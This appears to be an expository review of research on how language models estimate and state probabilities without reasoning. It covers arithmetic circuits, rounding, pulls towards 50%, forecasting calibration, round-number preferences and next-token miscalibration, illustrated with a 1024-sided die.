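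Most people don't put probability questions in symbols, so it matters whether a model can use the same arithmetic in word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The same small group of neurons did the arithmetic in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

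That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because by that stage the neurons in the successful run already carry information about the answer. The overlap between formats is more useful, because it suggests that when a model fails on a story about dice but succeeds on the bare sum, it has the right arithmetic available but doesn't supply it with the right inputs from the story.

### Rough answers are easier than exact ones

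None of these experiments covers a division like 172/1024, whose result is a decimal. Naganna and colleagues rounded quotients down to whole numbers, so the correct answer in their test would have been 0. Long multiplication is probably a closer comparison, because the network must combine all the digits of both numbers and can get part of the result right.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) asked small open models for products such as 592 × 392, which is 232,064. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off to measure its confidence in each digit. Two Llama 2 models gave the correct first digit, 2, with high confidence, but gave the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20% of runs, even though that digit can be found from 2 × 2 alone.

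A student multiplying by hand would instead find the last digit easier than the leading one, because long multiplication produces the last digit first, and the leading digit can depend on every carry before it. When Mistral 7B multiplied two five-digit numbers, it gave the correct leading digit an average probability of 0.99 and the correct last digit only 0.22, a wider gap than for shorter numbers. Supplying all the earlier digits raised the probability of the correct last digit to 0.55, although the last digit doesn't depend on them.

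Gambardella and colleagues think the models round the numbers before multiplying. For 592 × 392, multiplying 600 by 400 gives 240,000, which has the right first digit and the right number of digits. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not look for it inside the network, but it fits Anthropic's later finding that Claude uses a path that estimates the sum when it adds.

Rounding does little harm when the answer is a probability. A model that rounded 172/1024 to 170/1000 would answer 0.17, which is about 1% too high. If a quick answer is badly wrong, the cause is more likely a wrong count or formula. Very small probabilities are an exception, because the model also has to put the decimal point in the right place. An answer of 0.02 instead of 0.002 has the right leading digit but is ten times too large.

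### How much arithmetic fits into an immediate answer

Larger models can do much more than one division. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt generated 3,000 expressions, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2034. The prompt included ten other problems with their answers, and told the model to reply with only a number.

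The table shows the share of expressions that some of the models got right. One version of the prompt included the problem ten times in total, and another added the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem as filler.

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, plus filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
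| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o could still have used the prime number theorem despite its low score, because these expressions take five to seven operations and 1/6.931 takes one. However, it probably couldn't have used any method that needed a long calculation.

Repeating the problem may help because a model processes text from left to right. The network first processes the opening numbers before it has seen the rest of the expression, but when they are repeated, it can process them with the whole problem available. Filler text adds no layers, so it can't directly lengthen a chain of steps where each depends on the one before.

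One reader of the post suggested that filler might work just by signalling to the model that it should try to be correct. Greenblatt tested this on competition problems, where filler had raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. With a prompt that mentioned filler but contained none, it scored 46%. Numbers, dots and meaningless Latin text worked about equally well as filler. So the gain came from the extra tokens, not from the instructions or the tokens' content. On the arithmetic problems, however, counting to 1000 helped Opus 4.5 less than counting to 100, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with filler than without.

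The competition problems also roughly show how much human work an immediate answer can replace. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong secondary-school student (a typical qualifier for the AIME contest) three to four minutes. Its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, was therefore about 3.5 minutes as of December 2025. Both the times and the difficulty ratings are Opus 4.5's own rough estimates.

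Models have improved a lot since then. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of 500 arithmetic problems. On 897 competition problems, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%, and adding a count to 500 as filler raised Astra's score by about 12 points. Astra used no reasoning tokens in any of these runs.

Astra's time horizon is hard to estimate because so many of the tests are too easy for it. A direct fit to the main set of tests gives 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. Their final range of 15 to 40 minutes therefore depends partly on an assumption about tasks Astra never attempted. But the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only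 on mathematics, was 30 minutes, which is within that range.

A model at this level should easily be able to divide 172 by 1024, and the corrected formula adds only a subtraction. If its immediate answer about the die is wrong, it more likely started from the wrong number of primes or used the simple formula when it needed the corrected one.

### Estimating from similar cases

A model may not have stored the chance that a drug causes nausea in a particular kind of patient, and no theorem gives it. The model can instead start from a base rate, which is how common something is in a population before any details of the case are known, and adjust for the details. If it knows how often the drug causes nausea in adults generally, and that older patients tolerate similar drugs less well, it can raise its estimate for a patient of 80. This is like estimating the share of primes from known values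 nearby, except that the share of primes follows one smooth curve and patients differ in many ways at once.

This ability is hard to test because the training text may already contain the answer to any question whose answer is known. *OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, deals with this problem by calculating new statistics from American health survey records, PitchBook's data on company funding and Glassdoor job listings. A typical question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls within a given range.

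A program chose the conditions at random, up to three per question. It kept a combination only if enough records matched and the conditions made the average noticeably different from that of the whole dataset, since otherwise a model could have ignored the conditions and still scored well. Of the resulting 178 statistics, 19 have no conditions, such as the average weight of US adults, and may well appear in print. The other 159 describe groups so specific that few people would have had a reason to publish a figure for them. Renda and colleagues accept that some answers may still have leaked into the training text.

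The models replied with a probability distribution instead of a single number, choosing its type and parameters, so that the reply also showed the uncertainty of each estimate. For a proportion, such as the share of a group with some disease, the natural choice is a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 12 and 88, for example, is centred on 12% and puts most of its weight between 6% and 19%. Many of the questions concern averages, such as salaries and cholesterol levels, so the test measures estimation in general, not just of probabilities.

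Renda and colleagues judged the estimates by comparing them with averages from small samples of real records. They drew five records at random from the relevant group, for example five patients who met all the conditions, and used their average as an estimate. They also tried larger samples. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, came closer to the truth than the sample did.

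| Source of the statistics | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74.3% | 37.8% |
| Company funding | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Job listings | 37.0% | 8.7% |

The differences between subjects probably reflect the data as much as the model. Salaries in similar jobs don't vary enormously, so a few listings give a good average. Company funding is very uneven, and one huge investment can distort even a sample of thirty, so a general sense of what companies raise is more useful there.

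These win rates make the models look somewhat better than they are, because they don't measure how large the errors are. By average error, most of the models Renda and colleagues tested were no better than five records, and some were significantly worse. The estimates were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers combined o4-mini's estimate with five real records, the result beat the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

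The models were worse at judging how accurate their own estimates were. If a model's distributions are well calibrated, the true value should fall in each quarter of the distribution 25% of the time. For every model family, it fell in the lowest quarter more often than that, so the models tended to overestimate. Their distributions were too narrow for company funding and health, and too wide for jobs. Narrower distributions had smaller errors on the health questions, but not reliably on the others. So when a model gives a narrow range for an unfamiliar statistic, that may be little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

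The prompts asked the models to explain their reasoning in detail before giving a distribution, and o4-mini also reasons before it replies, so it is unknown how the models would do without reasoning. Changing o4-mini's reasoning effort made no important difference to its results, which suggests that the models were limited more by missing knowledge about these groups than by too little reasoning. If so, an immediate estimate might not be much worse. But without reasoning, the models might also drop the adjustments for each condition and give the average for the whole population, which the test was not designed to detect.

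## Falling back on 50% and drifting towards the middle

A model's reply of 50% can have three different explanations, all of which the 1024-sided die can illustrate. People often suspect that a model falls back on 50% when it can neither recall nor approximate an answer.

A model may answer 50% because that is correct, as it is for the chance of an even number when 512 of the 1024 numbers are even. It may also answer 50% because it has nothing to go on, for example when asked for the chance of a prime. The third explanation is a pull that moves every estimate towards the middle, so a model with a decent estimate of 17% for primes might answer 26%. A pull this mild gives 50% only when the estimate was already close to 50%, but a very strong one would turn every estimate into roughly 50%.

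### Fifty-fifty as a way of not knowing

The traditional argument for answering 50% is the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability if nothing favours one over another. The answer then depends on how someone divides the possibilities. For the probability that a 1024-sided die lands on a prime, dividing the rolls into prime and not prime gives 1/2, while dividing them into prime, composite and the number 1, which is neither, gives 1/3. Dividing them into the 1024 faces gives 172/1024, which is correct because the faces of a fair die are equally likely.

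People also answer 50% when they don't know. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys that asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found an odd peak at 50 in the answers. The peak disappeared when people used a scale with explicit options instead of giving any number they liked. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the peak to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to express uncertainty without meaning that the chance is one half.

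One way to separate the two meanings is to ask people which one they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A tester could ask a language model the same follow-up question, but its reply might be no more reliable than Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59.

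Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could easily have picked up this use of 50%. The surveys make that plausible, but they are not evidence about models.

### How a pull towards the middle could arise

The Bayesian sampler, a theory from psychology, explains why people's estimates might drift towards 50% even when they know something about the event. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) apply it to language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*.

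Suppose someone has to judge the chance of rolling a prime and can't count the primes. According to the theory, they imagine N rolls and note how many come up prime. When N is small, the raw share is a poor guide. Five imagined rolls often include no primes at all, and 0% would be a foolish answer. So the person blends the imagined rolls with a prior, which is an assumption they held beforehand. The prior acts like 2b extra rolls, b of them prime and b not. If x of the N imagined rolls are prime, the answer is

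(x + b) / (N + 2b).

If p is the probability that the person's knowledge supports, x is Np on average, so the average answer is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

For the die, with p = 0.168, five imagined rolls and b = 1, the average answer is (5 × 0.168 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1.84/7, or 0.263. Individual answers vary. About 40% of the time, none of the five rolls is prime and the answer is 1/7, or 0.143. Another 40% or so of the time, one roll is prime and the answer is 2/7, or 0.286.

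The average answer is 0.181 with 50 imagined rolls, which is much closer to the truth. With no imagined rolls, the answer is b/2b, or 0.5, for any event. In this theory, saying 50% to admit ignorance is therefore the extreme case of the pull towards the middle.

### Sums that should come to zero

A tester who doesn't know the correct probability can't detect the pull towards 50% from a single answer, or by checking whether the answers for an event and its opposite add up to 1. With the numbers above, the average answer for "not prime" is (5 × 0.832 + 1)/7, or 0.737, which still adds up to 1 with the average of 0.263 for "prime".

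Other rules of probability do reveal it. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Let A be rolling a prime and B rolling an even number. The true probabilities of A, B and "A or B" are 0.168, 0.499 and 0.667, so the first two add up to the third, as the rule requires. After the pull towards 50%, the average answers are 0.263, 0.499 and 0.619. The sum of the first two now exceeds the third by 0.143, or 1/7.

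The leftover comes from the prior, which makes each average answer 5/7 of the true probability plus 1/7. The parts that depend on the true probabilities cancel, but the rule adds two terms and subtracts only one, so 1/7 remains. A rule that adds and subtracts equally many terms should come to zero on average, and one that adds two more terms than it subtracts should be off by 2/7.

Zhu and Griffiths tested eight such rules on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as rain and cold, and half about political or social events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. They asked for each probability separately and told the models to reply only with a number. None of these models had hidden reasoning, so they answered immediately.

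As predicted, the size of the errors depended on how many more terms a rule added than it subtracted, as it does in people. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1, the setting at which the software draws tokens according to the network's own probabilities. Answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1. The theory predicts this too, because imagined samples differ most when both outcomes are about equally likely. Larger models made smaller errors and their answers varied less, but none was fully coherent.

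The results support a partial pull towards 0.5 more than a flat default. A model that always answered 0.5 would break the same rules in the same pattern, with the largest errors the theory allows. But its answers would never vary, and the answers to repeated questions did, so a flat default can't explain these results.

The results don't show what causes the pull towards 50%. In a rival theory, people draw samples but misread some of them at random. If someone misreads one imagined roll in seven, the average answer for primes is 0.168 × 6/7 + 0.832 × 1/7, which is again 0.263. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data can't separate the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-token prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but that description relies on an assumption they concede may fail for individual tokens. The results don't show that a network imagines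 rolls of a die, so N and b are best treated as a summary of how strongly a model's answers are pulled towards 50%.

### Whether later models still do it

Larger models still seem to update their probabilities better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families and reports that the larger and more capable ones follow Bayes' theorem more closely.

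Models still tend to give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting at least a given review score. When they asked each question in a new chat, the answers usually broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A model that can read its earlier answers can make the next one fit, so coherence within a single conversation is weak evidence of how the model formed the first number.

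Filbry and colleagues also tested immediate answers from five open models. They invented classes of protein, gave the models every probability needed to identify a sample, and asked how likely each class was after each experiment. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the right class as the most likely, but gave it too much or too little probability. A simple pull towards the middle would only make that probability too low. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answers.

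Reasoning also makes the leading models hard to compare with those of 2023. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models, all with reasoning on. The questions came with records, such as a news source's past accuracy. Each model gave the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, it also gave the pieces from which the same probability can be worked out:

P(X) = the sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z),

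where z runs through the possible hidden facts, such as whether the source is careful or careless. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the worked-out ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average.

Some of the other models had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were on average too high relative to the pieces, while those from Gemini 3.8 Flash were too low. So the remaining errors are not one bias that all models share with people. Potash used different rules and let the models reason, so today's leading models could still show the 2023 pattern when they answer immediately.

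### The same 50% with more or less evidence behind it

The different meanings of 50% should also differ in how easily new evidence changes the answer. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.6, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

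This is the Bayesian sampler's formula with b = 1 and real tosses in place of imagined ones, so a pull towards the middle is not always a mistake. Someone who has seen two tosses of an unfamiliar coin, both heads, should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 75%, not 100%. The pull is a mistake for the die because anyone can count the primes, and there is no reason to start from one half.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models treat a well-supported probability differently from a poorly supported one. They had nine open models, with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, answer with no intermediate text. Some prompts listed up to 64 coin tosses one by one, while others gave only the totals, such as 32 heads and 32 tails. The researchers then added the same 16 new tosses and measured how far each answer moved.

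From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

w = m × a / S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final answer still follows the old tosses, and S is how strongly it follows the new ones. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is four times S, so w is 16 × 4, or 64. It makes no difference whether that observer saw the full list or just the totals.

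The researchers asked the models either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the chance of heads on the next toss, and the choice of question made a large difference. The table shows how much 64 tosses affected the answers of five models from Alibaba's Qwen series.

| Model | Next 100 tosses: list | Next 100 tosses: totals | Next toss: list | Next toss: totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
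| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the same 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a list and 9 to 151 when given as totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. For the three smallest, it made little difference whether the totals described 8 tosses or 64, although 64 tosses are eight times as much evidence.

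Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and reconstruct that amount from the prompt each time. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the Qwen models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as between 58 and 67 tosses in either form.

When these models answer immediately, how far new evidence moves their answer depends heavily on how the prompt presents the earlier evidence. Adding evidence to see whether a 50% answer moves would therefore be a misleading way to tell whether it is firm or just a default.

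The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that immediate answers can change too little when the data change. If the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rises from 25% to 75%, an ideal observer's estimate rises by about 48 percentage points. When Li and colleagues asked for the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's estimate would have risen by only about one point. The other two small models' estimates moved more, but still by less than a third of the change in the list. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in writing, its estimate followed the list almost perfectly.

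The answers were not always this flat. Qwen3.8-27B followed the list almost perfectly without writing anything down, and the small models did better when asked about the next toss. Flat answers also need not be 50%, since an estimate that stayed at 60 heads for every list would be just as unresponsive.

### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging several answers reduces random errors, because they partly cancel, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer. In the example with five imagined rolls, the average of a thousand answers would be very close to 0.263 rather than 0.168.

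Jhang (2026) tested a version of this remedy in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. A model gave five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and a program took the weighted average. One question was whether a keen hiker and birdwatcher named Tomasz drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

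Jhang tried the method on several well-known biases, including anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant number in the question) and neglect of base rates. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect reached the size Jhang had set beforehand as large enough to matter, and it was an increase in error. In that test, the open model gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and was then asked how likely it was. The right answer is 100%, and asking for five estimates moved the model's answer further below it. This would be expected if the five estimates were spread out, because none of them can exceed 100%. Asking for a range of estimates can therefore create a drift towards the middle in such cases.

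A follow-up experiment found that the harm came from asking for weights, not from using them. On problems where Bayes' theorem gives the answer, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of taking a plain average of the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

These results provide little evidence about immediate answers. Five of the six model setups in the main study used reasoning, and none of the 45 planned tests involved the sixth, Qwen3-8B. The prompts let every model write some text before its final number. Jhang also did not test directly for a pull towards 50%.

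### Models that avoid the middle

Everyday judgments provide evidence against a general drift towards the middle. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCopa, a set of 210 questions. Each describes a situation and a possible effect, such as a drought and crop loss, and asks how likely the effect is on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people answered each question. Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each one 30 times with reasoning.

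People's answers clustered at both ends of the scale and around the middle, with many in between. The models rarely gave answers in the middle, though GPT-5 did so more often than the others. The models agreed with people fairly well on effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but much less well on the rest. For almost every question, a model's 30 answers varied less than the answers of different people.

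These questions have no known correct probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were overconfident and the people were right. The guide shown to both groups described 50 as a "totally even chance", which may have discouraged models from using 50 to mean "don't know", as explicit options removed the peak at 50 in the surveys from the 1990s. But people still used the middle far more than the models did.

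The reasoning itself may not explain the difference. On a sample of 30 questions, Kamath and colleagues found no case where more reasoning effort significantly changed a model's typical answer. They also tried Claude Opus 4.6, which appears to have answered immediately. At low and medium effort, its replies contained no reasoning summary and were always ten tokens long. It usually gave the same number all 30 times it was asked a question. The researchers left these results out of their main analysis because they could not tell what the model had done. The repetition is unlike the varied answers that the Bayesian sampler predicts, though it doesn't show that the answers were near 50.

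### Hedging in forecasts

Forecasting questions have outcomes, so researchers can check whether answers are too close to the middle. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that its forecasts did not perform significantly differently from a constant 50%. GPT-4 need not have answered 50% to get this result. A forecaster who always says 90%, and is right 70% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, the same as a forecaster who always says 50%.

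Models have since moved well past that level. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from several runs of OpenAI's o3, with reasoning and news searches. It scored about 0.11 on one standard set of questions, about the same as expert human forecasters. Yet the researchers report that models hedge, sometimes giving 0.6 for an event whose true probability is more like 0.85. They think this probably comes from training on human ratings of replies, which may reward caution.

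To correct for this, they moved each forecast p away from the middle with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is the square root of 3, about 1.73. A forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.67, one of 0.85 becomes 0.95, and one of 0.5 stays where it is. The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

That gain is weaker evidence of a bias in the model than it seems. The correction came after the system had combined several forecasts, and averaging by itself produces moderate numbers. For example, the average of a 0.9 forecast and a 0.5 forecast is 0.7. The expert human forecasts, which were also combined, did best with a correction of almost exactly the same strength.

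Alur and colleagues' examples are also mild. In one, o3 estimated the chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and lowered its estimate from 62% to 60%. That answer is near 50% mainly because the base rate is also near 50%. In another, o3 estimated a 98% chance that a swimming record would survive, then explicitly hedged against unknown events by lowering its estimate only to 97%.

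Later results don't show a consistent drift. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same kind of correction to GPT-5.1, again with news searches, and its score got 1.68% worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from an economic database. A correction that improves forecasts on one set of questions can therefore make them worse on another.

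*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models usually gave lower probabilities than betting markets to events that then happened. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely went near 100% even when the market was almost certain. This may suggest that models are more cautious than markets, but the comparison covers only events that happened, for which a higher forecast always looks better in hindsight. A fair test would also include events that seemed nearly certain but didn't happen.

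### Exact answers of 50%

There is little direct evidence that models default to 50% when they answer immediately. Brier scores don't show how often a model answers exactly 50%, and models made most of the recent forecasts after reasoning and searching. Zhu and Griffiths used immediate answers, but from 2023 models, and their results suggest a partial pull towards the middle rather than a peak at 50%. The blog post that introduced the die question bases its suggestion of a "50-50 heuristic" only on the models' bets, not on the probabilities they stated.

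One experiment, in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes an exact 50% from a gradual drift towards it. Models learned what several urns contained and then received a hesitant report about the colour of a chip that someone else had drawn. The researchers counted an answer of exactly 0.5 as a refusal to use the report. If models had only given the report less weight, many answers should have fallen just above 0.5. In every setup, at most 1.4% of sessions produced an answer above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6. In this task, then, 0.5 was a distinct reply, separated by a gap from answers that clearly used the report. But the models also had to justify their answers, so it is uncertain whether the same gap would appear if they gave only a number.

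## From an internal estimate to a written number or word

Suppose a model has worked out in one forward pass that the chance of rolling a prime is 0.168. It could write this as "0.17", "17%", "about one in six" or "unlikely". It can pick a common wording over a more accurate one, just as it can give the more common number 168 when the correct count of primes is 172.

The confidence a model reports can also depend on the answer format. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ratings given as a whole number from 0 to 100 with ratings given as one of five labels, such as "fairly confident". The results depended on the format, so ratings on the two scales aren't interchangeable.

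### What rounding hides

People usually round probabilities to a multiple of five or ten. The table shows what that would do to several estimates for the die.

| Source of the estimate | Unrounded | Nearest 5% | Nearest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled count, 172/1024 | 16.8% | 15% | 20% |
| Simple prime formula | 14.4% | 15% | 10% |
| Corrected prime formula | 16.9% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of primes up to 100 | 25% | 25% | 20% or 30% |
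| Correct estimate pulled towards the middle (five imagined rolls) | 26.3% | 25% | 30% |
| 50-50 default | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reply of 15% could come from a recalled count or either formula. A reply of 25% could come from a model that used the wrong range of numbers or one that had the right estimate but shifted it towards the middle. Rounding to tens separates the simple formula from the recalled count, but it widens the gap between them from 2.4 percentage points to 10. GPT-4o's answer near 0.144 was a useful clue only because it hadn't been rounded.

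The loss between a model's internal estimate and its written answer matters less for most everyday purposes. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief from many replies about the same case. They found that in the best models, a single stated probability kept over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance.

### How often models give round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured rounding in six models. Each model answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then gave its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The table shows results for four of the models.

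| Model | Most common rating | How often it gave that rating | Accuracy at that rating | Ratings that were multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 88.7% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings. Smaller models' ratings can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

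These ratings are of the models' own answers, which are usually correct, so they don't show that models would give high numbers for the chance of an event. The preference for multiples of five is more likely to carry over to event probabilities. It persisted when Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73. Only 15 of those 74 numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 76.8% of GPT-5.2's ratings. On a scale from 3 to 38, their share was still 58.3%, and 18.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

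Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better. But each step is worth five percentage points, so estimates of 16.8% and 14.4% for the die would both become 3, which would not help anyone trying to identify how a model reached its estimate.

They suggest that models prefer round numbers because those numbers are common in training text. As support, they report that multiples of five received 92.4% of the weight on Llama 4 Maverick's five most likely tokens. But the software chooses the reply from those weights, so a model that gives round answers would put more weight on round numbers whatever the cause. The models may also have learned to round from people, which is slightly different from preferring common tokens.

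Answers about the world also cluster near the ends of the scale. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models judged how likely a statement about a described scene was to be true. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, it also reduced how far answers moved when the model received new information, by up to 13.7 points. The statements have no known correct probabilities, so some of the extreme answers may have been reasonable. Extreme answers still cause a practical problem, because a model that starts at 100% can't raise its answer when it receives supporting information.

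### Ninety-eight blue marbles and ninety-nine red

Next-token probabilities can be far from the correct odds, even though the network computes them to many decimal places, without the rounding of a written answer. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether these probabilities match odds given in the text. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour of the marble. The correct probability of red is 99/197, or just over 50%, but GPT-4o put 99.7% on "red".

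The 165,000 versions of the marble problem varied the wording, the numbers, the colours and their order. Two smaller sets used other stories, such as lightning striking one of two kinds of tree, and random draws from a range of numbers. Lovering and colleagues tested eight open models, each before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant), and four of OpenAI's chat models. They added up the weights on different spellings of the same word, such as "red" and "Red".

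None of the twelve chat models came close to the right odds. On the marble problems, they all did worse than a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous colour, and worse than random splits no more uneven than about 73 to 27. The models therefore erred by putting too much weight on one option, which is the opposite of a 50-50 default.

The colour a model favoured was often not the likelier one. When purple came first in the text and white second, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 combinations of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried. When white came first, it tended to favour the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second colour. A larger difference in how often the two numbers appear in ordinary text went with worse results on the marble problems in models without instruction tuning, but with better results in OpenAI's chat models.

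Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to continue with one of the colours. On the marble problems, for example, Mixtral 8x7B's probability of doing so rose from 36% to 99%. But tuning also concentrated the probability on a single option, so the models' probabilities had only about half the spread (measured as entropy) of the correct odds.

The 99.7% measures how reliably GPT-4o will write "red" when finishing the story. It doesn't contradict a correct stated probability, because finishing the story requires naming one colour rather than reporting the odds. A person who had to name a colour and wanted to be right as often as possible would say "red" every time, while knowing that this would be wrong almost half the time. Lovering and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o for the odds, but it could presumably still answer "about 50%".

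This defence has a limit, because the researchers told the chat models to match their outputs to the numbers in the text, and the models failed. That instruction may be hard to follow. A model can write 99/197 as an answer, but here it has to adjust the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which never appear in the text. The failure matters to anyone who uses a model for simulation. A program that asked GPT-4o for a thousand draws from this bag at temperature 1 would get about 997 red marbles.

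Similarly, a model that completes "The die landed on a number that is" with 95% of the weight on "composite" may still accurately estimate the probability of a prime at 16.8%.

### The same facts in a question and in a sentence

In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave models the same facts in two forms. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the chance of an outcome, and completed sentences that stopped just before the outcome. The 2026 version of the paper covers ten open models, from Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to Qwen3-235B, and about 1,300 scenarios, most of them involving dice or coins.

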